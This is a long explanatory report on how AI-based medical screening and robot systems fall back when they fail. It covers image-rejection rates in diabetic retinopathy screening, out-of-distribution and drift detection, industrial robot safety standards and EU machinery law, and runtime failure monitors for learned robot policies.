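Google tested its eye-screening system in Thailand, where the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. The country had about 4.5 million of these patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses had been sending photographs to specialists and waiting up to ten weeks for a result, while the system could in principle give one in under ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of nurses and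 interviews with them at 11 clinics.

Google's eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a set standard, but the nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that blurred or dark areas could hide the anatomy the system needed to analyze.

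Patients whose images the system rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system processed the images remotely.

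Referral works as a fallback only if specialists can see the extra patients. If Thailand had met its 60% screening target and the system had rejected the photographs of a fifth of those patients, each of the 200 specialists would have received about 2,700 extra referrals a year. During the study, the team stopped referring these patients automatically. Eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs alongside the patients' records and decided who needed to travel. A clinician still handles the cases the system rejects, but many patients avoid the trip.

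### What later deployments found

Refusals have remained common since the pivotal trial and the Thai field study. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) describes a larger Thai trial of 7,651 patients. The clinics referred 31.5% of them for eye disease, poor vision or an unusable image, and specialists checked every photograph as a precaution.

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, sampled 4,537 images after Google's system had screened about 600,000 patients. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, compared IDx-DR with another system, RetCAD, on 1,716 patients photographed without eye drops at a German diabetes centre. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports on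 686 eyes photographed at an Indian community health centre.

| Study and system | Refused by the software | Unusable according to human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Brant and colleagues, Google's system | 20.9% of images | 13.1% of images |
| Poschkamp and colleagues, IDx-DR | 25.5% of patients, plus 7.8% without a full set of photographs | 29.1% of patients, including those without photographs |
| Poschkamp and colleagues, RetCAD | 7.0% of patients flagged but still scored, plus 5.7% without photographs | The same 29.1% |
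| Indian health centre, a third system | 0.6% of eyes | 7.3% of eyes |

IDx-DR refused 28% of the German patients who had a full set of photographs, close to the 27% it would have refused in its own trial without drops. The gap between the trial and the German clinic is therefore probably due more to the drops than to the software. The ophthalmologist who read the same German photographs found nearly as many of them unusable.

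Poschkamp and colleagues give two sensitivities for IDx-DR, 90.2% if patients without a result are excluded and 52.7% if they are counted as missed. Of the 313 patients with moderate or severe retinopathy, the device flagged 165, cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. If a clinic referred every patient who was flagged or got no result, 295 of the 313 (94%) would see an ophthalmologist. But it would refer 900 of its 1,716 patients, so the device would avoid only about half of the examinations.

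Unlike IDx-DR, RetCAD scores even poor photographs. At its maker's thresholds, the clinic would refer only 369 patients but miss 13 severe cases, compared with two for IDx-DR. When the team lowered the referral threshold, RetCAD also missed two severe cases, with 766 referrals. That was still fewer referrals than with IDx-DR, because RetCAD treated slight signs of disease as suspicious instead of rejecting so many photographs. The comparison somewhat overstates RetCAD's performance, because the team chose the new threshold using the same patients.

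In India, Google's system rejected at least 351 of the 4,537 images that specialists could read. Its developers had made the quality check strict to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis. The check rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients, possibly because cataracts and small pupils are more common with age. These figures count images, and the share of patients rejected may differ because each patient has two eyes and can have photographs retaken.

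The system at the Indian health centre had the opposite problem and refused too few eyes. Human readers found 50 eyes unusable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the software accepted 46 of the 50. Its low refusal rate of 0.6% is mostly a sign of a weak check rather than good performance.

Human readers also disagree about which images are unusable. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) found that they rejected between 3% and 27% of images. It also cites evidence that half of the patients with unusable images have significant eye disease, which is a strong reason not to send them home. Published accuracy figures often don't reflect this problem because they exclude unusable images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review in which about 30 studies did this.

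### A sharp photograph of another disease

A quality check detects changes in appearance, such as blur or poor exposure. It isn't a full out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, because a sharp photograph can show a disease the model never learned. IDx-DR looks for the small bleeds, swollen vessels and fatty deposits typical of diabetic retinopathy, but not for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, or macular degeneration, which damages the central retina.

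In the pivotal trial, 11 participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 26 had deposits or thinning of the kind seen in macular degeneration. All of their photographs passed the quality check. The device returned "not detected" for six of the 11 and for 13 of the 26. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six have glaucoma, but stress that they did not design the trial to measure this.

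The device worked as labelled in these cases, since its label doesn't cover other diseases. But a patient may take "not detected" to mean that their eyes are healthy. Other eye diseases are common in this group. The 2019 study of human readers cites a figure of 44% for patients in one kind of remote screening programme. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) reports that the maker's newer handheld version has essentially the same quality system. The newer version presumably has the same gap.

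Even a good OOD detector might not solve the problem. The developers trained the lesion detectors on image patches from people with and without retinopathy. If some of those people had macular degeneration, the training data includes its deposits as examples of "no retinopathy". The photograph would then resemble the training data, and the OOD detector would be unlikely to flag it. A second model trained to recognize the other common eye diseases would be a more direct solution, although it would not help with rare ones.

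### How detectors do on unfamiliar medical images

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detection methods on 14 medical datasets. Engineers can add any of these methods to a finished model without retraining it. None of the datasets contains retinal photographs, so the results bear only indirectly on eye screening. The team trained three models and gave each one three kinds of unfamiliar image.

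| Model's task | Changed appearance | Changed content | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell dividing cells from lookalikes in tumour tissue | Other scanners | Other tumour types, from humans and dogs | Cervical and breast cells prepared with other stains |
| Name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Surgical smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal brains on MRI | Another scanner or type of MRI | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | Hearts and abdomens |

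The column on changed content is closest to the problem of a disease the model has not learned. The next table gives the AUROC scores from that column for six of the methods, where 50% is chance. Its last column gives the average FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts.

| Method | Cells | Surgery | Brain scans | Average | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
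| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 12.0% |
| ViM (features and output combined) | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 48.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% | 51.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% | 62.6% |
| Softmax probability | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 91.7% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 92.3% |

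The winning score is misleading, as Gutbrod and colleagues warn. The method measures distance in every part of the network, including the early layers, which respond to edges and colours. It separated one group of cells almost perfectly when the species, cell type, scanner and laboratory had all changed. When only the cell type changed, its performance fell sharply. Much of its success therefore comes from recognizing different equipment. A clinic would need the detector most when the equipment stays the same, because a patient with a disease the model has not learned is photographed with the same camera as everyone else.

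Scores based on the model's output failed to flag unfamiliar images because the models were often more confident on them than on ordinary ones. The surgery model gave its "grasper" label an average probability of 79% on ordinary images and 94% on images of robotic instruments operating on pigs. The brain model was about as confident as usual when it labeled brains normal in scans from a collection of stroke patients.

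Scores based on a model's output tend to do better on everyday photographs, but on medical images they tend to fall behind scores based on the model's internal features. ViM came closest to working on both, averaging 80.7% on the medical sets and 72.1% on photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may make their features easier to separate, but they leave the explanation open.

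These scores are probably higher than a hospital would get, because the team tuned each method on a separate sample of the same unfamiliar datasets it later used for testing. A hospital has no sample of a disease it hasn't anticipated. When such diseases are rare, false alarms can also outnumber the cases caught. Suppose ten of every 1,000 patients have a disease the model wasn't trained on. At ViM's average rate, the detector would catch about five of them and reject about 50 of the other patients.

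### Noticing a new disease across many patients

A hospital may still notice that its patients as a group have changed, even if a detector can't recognize one unusual patient. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital group. The period includes the arrival of COVID-19, which was not in the model's training data.

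The team turned each X-ray into a list of numbers from an autoencoder, together with the model's own outputs for 14 findings. They then compared an older batch A with a newer batch B using the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

Here k measures how similar two X-rays are. The first two terms compare X-rays within each batch, and the last compares X-rays across the batches. If A and B come from the same population, the terms nearly cancel. To judge whether a result is too large to be due to chance, the test shuffles the X-rays between the batches many times and counts how often the shuffled batches differ at least as much as the real ones. The team treated the result as evidence of drift if this happened in fewer than 5% of the shuffles.

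The test detected the first wave of COVID-19, but with a delay, probably because each comparison used 500 X-rays from a period of about 30 days, with another 30 days between the two batches. The model's average accuracy hardly changed during the wave. It may still have been right about findings such as a cloudy lung without having been trained on the new cause. But a hospital that tracked only accuracy would have had no sign that its patients had changed.

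Detecting smaller changes required far more X-rays. The team replaced a growing share of the newer batch with X-rays of men. With 4,000 X-rays in each batch, the test detected the change once the replaced share reached 40%. With 500, it never did, even at 50%. The hospital group took an average of about 130 usable X-rays a day, so it would need about a month to collect a batch of 4,000. A clinic that takes ten a day would need more than a year.

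The test was also more sensitive to some groups of patients than others, for reasons the team could not explain. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger it, but for patients over 65 it took 30% more. A hospital with an ageing population could therefore wait a long time for an alarm.

Kore and colleagues argue that drift tests are still worth running because accuracy checks can go out of date. Suppose a hospital checks the model every month on 90 men and ten women, and the model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women. The check gives an accuracy of 91%. If the hospital later treats nine women for every man, the true accuracy falls to 81%, but the monthly check still gives 91%. With a drift alarm, the staff would know to change the sample.

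### A miss that surfaces months later

A wrong "not detected" result looks the same as a right one, so the patient goes home reassured. People with mild or no retinopathy are usually advised to come back in a year, but many come back later or not at all. Brant and colleagues cite evidence that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow, go blind within five years.

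By the time a patient notices vision loss, it is hard to say whether the device missed the disease or the disease developed after the screening. Someone would have to find the old photograph and have a specialist read it again. The patient may also have moved to another doctor who has never heard of the device.

Each clinic also sees too few cases to notice a pattern. In the pivotal trial, the device missed one of the 38 people whose retinopathy threatened their sight, or one in 819 people with a result. At that rate, a practice that screens 500 patients a year would miss one such person about every 20 months. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using the device. If each screened that many patients, they would miss about 600 such people a year. These estimates rest on a single missed case, so the true rate could easily be several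 times higher or lower.

The same review notes that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract. This is unusual, and such a contract helps only patients who discover that the device was wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models* (2026) points out that for most systems it is hard to establish whether the hospital, the developer or the operator is responsible for a missed diagnosis.

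Brant and colleagues estimated how common such misses are by having specialists re-read a sample of about 400 photographs each quarter. The results include only grades on which three specialists agreed. Google's system had referred every patient with severe or proliferative retinopathy. It had failed to refer 3.7% of those with any sight-threatening disease, about 15 people in the sample, all of whom had swelling of the central retina. If such misses were as common among all 600,000 patients screened as in the sample, the system would have failed to refer about 2,000 people with sight-threatening disease.

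Many of those 2,000 probably still received care. At the hospitals in the programme, an ophthalmologist also examined every patient, and at the vision centres, one reviewed the cases remotely. At the diabetes clinics, patients had only the photograph and the software's grade, so a missed case could go unnoticed until the next screening or until the patient's sight began to fail.

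## What robot and machinery safety rules require

An industrial robot can weld car bodies without interpreting anything, unlike eye-screening software, which has to interpret a photograph to be useful. Engineers can therefore protect workers with fences, sensors that react to any object, and limits on the robot's speed and force. None of these has to recognize a person, so it doesn't matter whether the person looks unfamiliar.

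### Safety functions in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool and the cell (the guarded area around the robot). ISO published new editions of both in 2025. The new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

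To specify a safety function, engineers name the event that triggers it, the reaction, the safe state that should result and the reliability it needs (DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1 (July 2023)* gives the list). IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, sets out the default reliability for some of the functions in Part 2:

| Safety function | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous movement stops when somebody presses a button | PL c or SIL 1 |
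| Protective stop | Hazardous movement stops when a protective device, such as a light curtain, detects something | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | The robot moves at no more than 250 mm per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

The protective stop is the standard fallback for industrial robots. It must meet a stricter safety level than the emergency stop, presumably because it has to work when nobody has noticed the danger.

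### Performance levels and failure rates

The performance levels (PL) come from ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of a machine's controls. The safety integrity levels (SIL) come from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Each performance level allows a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that would disable the safety function. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* gives the ranges below for the 2006 edition of ISO 13849.

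| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in | Nearest SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 14 months of continuous use | – |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 3 |

A company running 1,000 protective stops at PL d around the clock could have almost nine dangerous failures a year. A failure would injure someone only if they entered the cell before maintenance staff found the fault.

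ISO 13849 gives a method for choosing a performance level (PL) but doesn't set one for each application (ISO, 2023, scope). The method is similar to the addition used to work out the car industry's ASIL grades. Engineers start at level a, then go up two levels if the injury would be irreversible, one more if people are often exposed to the hazard, and one more if they could hardly avoid it. A robot that could crush a worker who seldom enters the cell and has no time to escape needs PL d, which is also the default for the protective stop.

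### A person walks into the cell

Suppose a fence surrounds a robot arm, with one opening for pallets. A light curtain, a row of parallel infrared beams, covers the opening.

1. A worker walks through the opening and blocks at least one beam.
2. The receiver loses the light and switches off its output signal.
3. A safety controller triggers the protective stop, and the arm brakes.
4. The arm stays still until somebody outside has checked that the cell is empty and pressed a reset button.

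The arm has to stop before the worker can reach it, which sets the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger:

s = v·t + c

A light curtain must be at least vt + c from the robot arm's reach, where v is the worker's speed, t is the time from the blocked beam to standstill, and c allows for a hand that reaches through before the body blocks a beam. With common design values of 1.6 metres per second for v and 0.85 metres for c, and a stopping time of half a second, the minimum distance is 1.65 metres.

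The light curtain would stop the arm just the same for a child or for someone in a costume carrying a large object. It measures only whether light arrives and has no training data, so no person can be out of distribution for it. SMIRK's autoencoder, by contrast, cancelled braking for a road worker, presumably because he looked unlike the pedestrians in its training data. The curtain also stops the arm for a stray pallet or a falling sheet of cardboard, but the only loss is some production time.

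A camera with a neural network would have trouble reaching the same level. If somebody enters once an hour and the network misses one entry in 1,000, the stop fails 10⁻³ times an hour, which is 1,000 times the limit for PL d. Adding an OOD monitor that caught 90% of those misses would still leave the rate 100 times too high. The comparison is slightly inexact, because the hourly rates describe hardware failures and ISO 13849 deals with design errors through rules on development. But a worker is in the same danger whether the stop fails because the network missed them or because a relay broke.

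The light curtain detects a worker only while they block its beams, so a colleague could restart the arm after the worker has stepped inside. The usual remedies are a reset button placed where the person pressing it can see the cell clearly, and a laser scanner that watches the floor. A scanner depends on reflected light, so very dark clothing is harder for it to detect, and manufacturers test for that. Clothing can therefore affect a simple sensor too, but engineers know that the relevant property is how much light the clothing reflects, and they can measure it.

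### Limits on separation and force

Some robots work beside people without a fence. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the earlier ISO specification for these collaborative robots. That specification includes two main ways to protect people from a moving arm.

One is to keep a minimum distance that depends on speed. With the person approaching at speed vₕ, the robot at speed vᵣ, a reaction time tᵣ, a braking time tₛ and a braking distance b, the robot must start to stop when the gap falls to:

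d = vₕ·(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣ·tᵣ + b + margin

If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds, d is 0.89 metres plus a margin for measurement errors. If the arm moves twice as fast and takes twice as long to brake, d rises to 1.92 metres plus the margin.

The other way is to allow contact but keep it gentle. For a brief collision, the speed limit is roughly

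v ≤ F / √(μ·k), with 1/μ = 1/mₕ + 1/mᵣ

where F is the largest acceptable force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and mₕ and mᵣ are the moving masses of the body part and the robot. Suppose a chest can take 280 newtons and has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, with masses of 40 kg for the upper body and 10 kg for the arm. The arm may then move at about 0.63 metres per second. For Class I robots, the less hazardous of two classes, the new edition also specifies a test of the maximum force, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*.

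Neither method has to identify the person, but the force limit depends on assumptions about the person and the tool. A child's chest may tolerate less force than an adult's, and a force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause serious injury from a knife. In a factory, the employer controls who enters and what the robot holds, but nobody has that control in a kitchen.

### Robots that cannot simply stop

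A protective stop works well in a cell because a stationary arm is harmless and a fence keeps most people away. Other robots lack one or both of these advantages.

A mobile robot in a warehouse can use a laser scanner to stop for obstacles in its path. The scanner usually scans only a thin horizontal plane near the floor, so it may miss a raised fork, an overhanging table or the edge of a loading dock. Stopping is usually safe, but a robot that stops in a fire exit creates a new hazard.

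A household robot has to touch people and their belongings, and the danger may depend on what an object is. If a protective stop halts a robot that is ironing a shirt, the hot iron stays on the cloth. A distance sensor can't distinguish a cup of water from a cup of bleach when the robot hands one to a child.

An out-of-distribution detector may raise an alarm while a surgical robot has a needle in a patient. Cutting power could let the arm sag, and holding it rigid could tear tissue if the patient moves. The alarm is of little use unless the surgeon can safely take over and withdraw the instrument.

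A walking robot falls over if it loses power. If its mass is 70 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules. By comparison, a 10 kg arm moving at the reduced speed of 250 mm per second has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy. The robot could kneel or sit down instead, but it has to keep its balance to do so. If a learned policy controls the balance and an unfamiliar floor triggered the alarm, the fallback relies on the same policy that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable.

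### Standards for service and walking robots

ISO has separate standards for several of these machines, and the newest are unfinished.

| Robot | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | ISO 10218 | New edition in 2025 |
| Driverless industrial truck | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
| Service robot, at home or in a business | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a revision awaiting approval in mid-2026 |
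| Industrial robot that balances itself | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in mid-2026 |

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is the final draft of the revised ISO 13482, registered for formal approval in July 2025. It covers personal and commercial robots and bases its requirements on the conditions in which robots and people touch. It excludes industrial and medical robots, so surgical robots remain under the medical device rules.

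Existing standards did not fully cover walking robots in factories. According to the proposal to ISO for a new standard, ISO 3691-4 excludes machines that must actively balance, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industrial settings. The resulting draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. A finished standard is therefore unlikely before mid-2028, and it will apply only in industrial environments. Companies that sell walking robots before then have to decide how such a machine should stop and justify that decision themselves.

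### Self-evolving behaviour in the EU Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary, but machinery sold in the EU must meet legal safety requirements. From 20 January 2027, these will come from the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive, and according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there will be no period in which manufacturers can choose between the two.

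Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for six higher-risk categories they must use an outside organization, called a notified body. Two of these categories concern systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One covers such systems sold separately as safety components. The other covers machines with such systems built in, and the notified body has to assess only the built-in system.

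The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning after it is installed clearly qualifies, but most safety cameras would use a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, argues that a model trained before deployment can also qualify if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on that training.

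The wording favours a narrower reading. Manufacturers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, and a frozen network doesn't evolve. The purpose of the list favours the broader one, because the European Commission is to put a high-risk category on it when harmonised standards are lacking or methods of risk assessment are uncertain. Both are true of a frozen network that has to recognize people. (Harmonised standards are European standards that give a manufacturer a presumption of compliance.)

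The choice affects some products much more than others:

| Product | If "self-evolving" includes frozen networks | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Self-assessment, if harmonised standards cover it fully | The same |
| Person-detecting camera sold as a safety component | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover it fully |
| The same camera system built into a forklift by its manufacturer | Notified body | Usually self-assessment |
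| Robot arm with a learned policy, guarded by a light curtain | Self-assessment of the arm | The same |

The dispute may not matter yet for the separate camera, because there were no harmonised standards on AI under the regulation in August 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The forklift is the main concern, because the narrow reading would let its manufacturer approve a safety-critical network without outside assessment. The dispute does not affect the robot arm, because its learned policy performs no safety function.

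The European Commission's expert group on machinery is drafting a guide that will cover AI. According to the Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the guide will not be binding, so a court could eventually have to decide what the rules mean.

The regulation also requires that the controls of self-evolving machines keep them within their defined task and movement space and allow them to be corrected at any time. Manufacturers must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. For example, a robot may learn a faster path for its arm, but it may not shrink the zone in which it has to stop for people.

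### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 a European Union law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took machinery out of the part of the EU AI Act that applies directly to high-risk products. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

In a *Joint industry position*, industry groups had urged the Commission to postpone the compulsory outside assessment of machine-learning safety functions by at least 24 months. EUROGIP's account of the Omnibus mentions no such delay and confirms the January 2027 date.

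Trade unions object to the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognize a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani fear that workers will have weaker protection until 2028, and perhaps afterwards if the Commission relaxes the requirements.

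They are right about the gap but overstate it by writing that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The regulation requires self-evolving machines to record data on the decisions of their safety software, and the data must be kept for a year. But the data is kept for national authorities that make a reasoned request, so the driver and the safety representative in the example might never see it. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, the forklift might not have to keep the data at all.

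### AI inside a safety function and outside it

IEC 61508 was written for conventional hardware and software, and its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, offers guidance on combining that approach with AI. It distinguishes three uses, which the robot cell can illustrate:

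- AI performs part of a safety function, as when a camera network triggers the protective stop.
- A conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls, as when a light curtain stops an arm with a learned policy.
- AI helps engineers to develop a safety function, for instance by writing code for the safety controller.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains advice and no mandatory requirements, according to Nemko. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, covers the same three uses, according to BSI, the British standards body. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026.

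Guarding the AI with a conventional safety function is much easier to justify. Engineers can show that a light curtain and its controller reach PL d without knowing anything about the policy that moves the arm, and they don't have to repeat the work when somebody retrains it. The design resembles runtime assurance for aircraft and has the same weakness: it works only if a simple measurement can detect the danger. Engineers can detect most of the dangers of an industrial arm by measuring distance, speed and force, but few of the dangers of a robot that gives people medicine. Designers of that robot would have to put AI inside the safety function and find a way to show that it fails rarely enough.

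### Whether any of these texts requires OOD detection

None of the rules in force requires OOD detection. The Machinery Regulation doesn't mention it, and ISO 10218, ISO 13849, IEC 61508 and the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 don't require it. TR 5469 can't require it because it is a technical report, but drafters could still add a requirement to ISO 25785 or TS 22440.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring out-of-distribution detection in a general rule that protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A light curtain can meet this rule by checking its own beams and circuits. A camera that detects people with a neural network could become ineffective without any hardware fault, for example if there is steam on the lens or someone wears an unfamiliar kind of protective suit. The manufacturer would arguably have to make the system detect such inputs and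 stop the machine.

That argument is limited because the requirements apply only under the conditions the manufacturer foresees and in "foreseeable abnormal situations". A manufacturer can foresee steam in a food factory, for example, and test for it specifically. A general OOD detector would be most useful for inputs that nobody could have anticipated, but the legal duty may not cover them.

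## Robots with learned policies: detecting failure during a task

A light curtain can stop a robot arm before it hits a worker, but engineers need a monitor on the learned policy to detect that the arm is about to drop a glass. Most of these policies come from imitation learning, in which a network trains on recordings of people demonstrating a task. Researchers test a monitor on complete attempts at a task, called runs, and count how many failed runs set off an alarm and how many successful runs set off a false one.

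### Why a strange scene is a poor sign of failure

A robot's mistakes change what its camera shows next, whereas an image classifier's mistakes don't affect the next photograph. If a gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the cup tilts, and the training recordings may contain no tilted cups. The policy is then more likely to make a second mistake, which takes the robot further from the situations it was trained on. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a policy makes 300 decisions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 26%.

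Failed runs therefore tend to pass through unfamiliar states, so many researchers treat failure detection as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. But unfamiliar states are often harmless. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) simulated two mobile robots closing a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that compared the robots' observations with those from ordinary runs raised false alarms in all of these successful runs.

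A run can also fail while everything looks normal. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) warn in *VLA-FAIL* that their monitor can miss failures in which a robot confidently stops too soon or ignores its instructions.

Whether a change matters depends on the task. A spatula beside a towel is harmless if the robot's arms never go near it, but not if it lies where the robot will next fold the towel. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes a monitor that accounts for this. During development, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, marks which relationships between objects matter in successful demonstrations. In operation, the monitor weights each relationship by its importance, so a change in an unimportant one should add little to the score.

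### Conformal prediction

Most of the monitors in this section get their thresholds from conformal prediction, a method that uses past scores to set a limit with a known false-alarm rate. Suppose a robot completes 19 successful runs, and engineers record the highest score in each. They want at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in a new successful run. For n runs and a false-alarm rate α, they sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position

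k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 7.2, the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds 7.2. A new successful run is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 20th among the 20 runs. It exceeds the limit only if it ranks 19th or 20th, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20. Because the engineers used the highest score in each run, the 10% applies to a whole run and not to each image.

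The scores can follow any distribution, but the method assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that the new run comes from the same mix of conditions as the 19 old ones. A new task, a dimmer lamp or a retrained policy can break this assumption. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it while catching only about 10% of failures.

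The number of runs limits the guarantee too. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest score guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or 9%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 runs.

### Sentinel: checking for erratic and stalled robots

Agia and colleagues designed their monitor, Sentinel, for policies that plan several actions at a time. It works as follows:

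1. The policy plans the next h actions, the robot carries out the first k, and the policy plans again from new images.
2. The old and new plans overlap for h − k actions. The monitor samples many versions of each plan and measures how far apart the two groups are.
3. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.
4. Meanwhile, a vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and classifies the run as "ok" or "failure".

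The monitor compares groups of plans because there may be several good ways to do a task. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, so two individual plans may differ even when nothing is wrong. A robot that keeps switching between left and right is probably failing.

The consistency check is meant to catch erratic movement, which can quickly cause damage. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, is meant to catch robots that stall, or that move smoothly but put an object in the wrong place. It took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is tolerable only because these failures are usually less urgent.

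With the unfamiliar boxes, the consistency check detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successful attempts. In other simulations, where the policy mostly failed without moving erratically, it detected only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised the detection rate to 93%, but also raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points.

On a real robot that had to push a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures, on average 9.6 seconds into the run, and raised one false alarm in ten successes. The sample is very small, and a monitor that catches only 74% of failures would still have a 5% chance of catching all ten. Agia and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate but had only ten runs to calibrate it, too few to guarantee that rate. The guarantee also doesn't cover the vision-language model. They note that Sentinel detects failures as they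 happen and does not predict them.

### FAIL-Detect: learning from successes only

Sampling many plans is slow. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that Sentinel's consistency check took 1.45 seconds per decision with 256 sampled plans, while their own monitor, FAIL-Detect, took about 0.04 seconds. FAIL-Detect also needs no examples of failure, which are hard to collect and can't cover every way a task might go wrong.

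Its best score comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. An observation O is a list of image features and robot measurements. In operation, the network turns each new observation into a list z, and the score is

s(O) = ‖z‖²

A familiar observation should produce ordinary noise, with a score close to the number of entries in the list (274 when the task is placing a nut on a peg). Unfamiliar observations tend to score higher.

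The threshold changes during the run, because even successful runs may score higher at some moments, such as when the gripper closes:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h · w(t)

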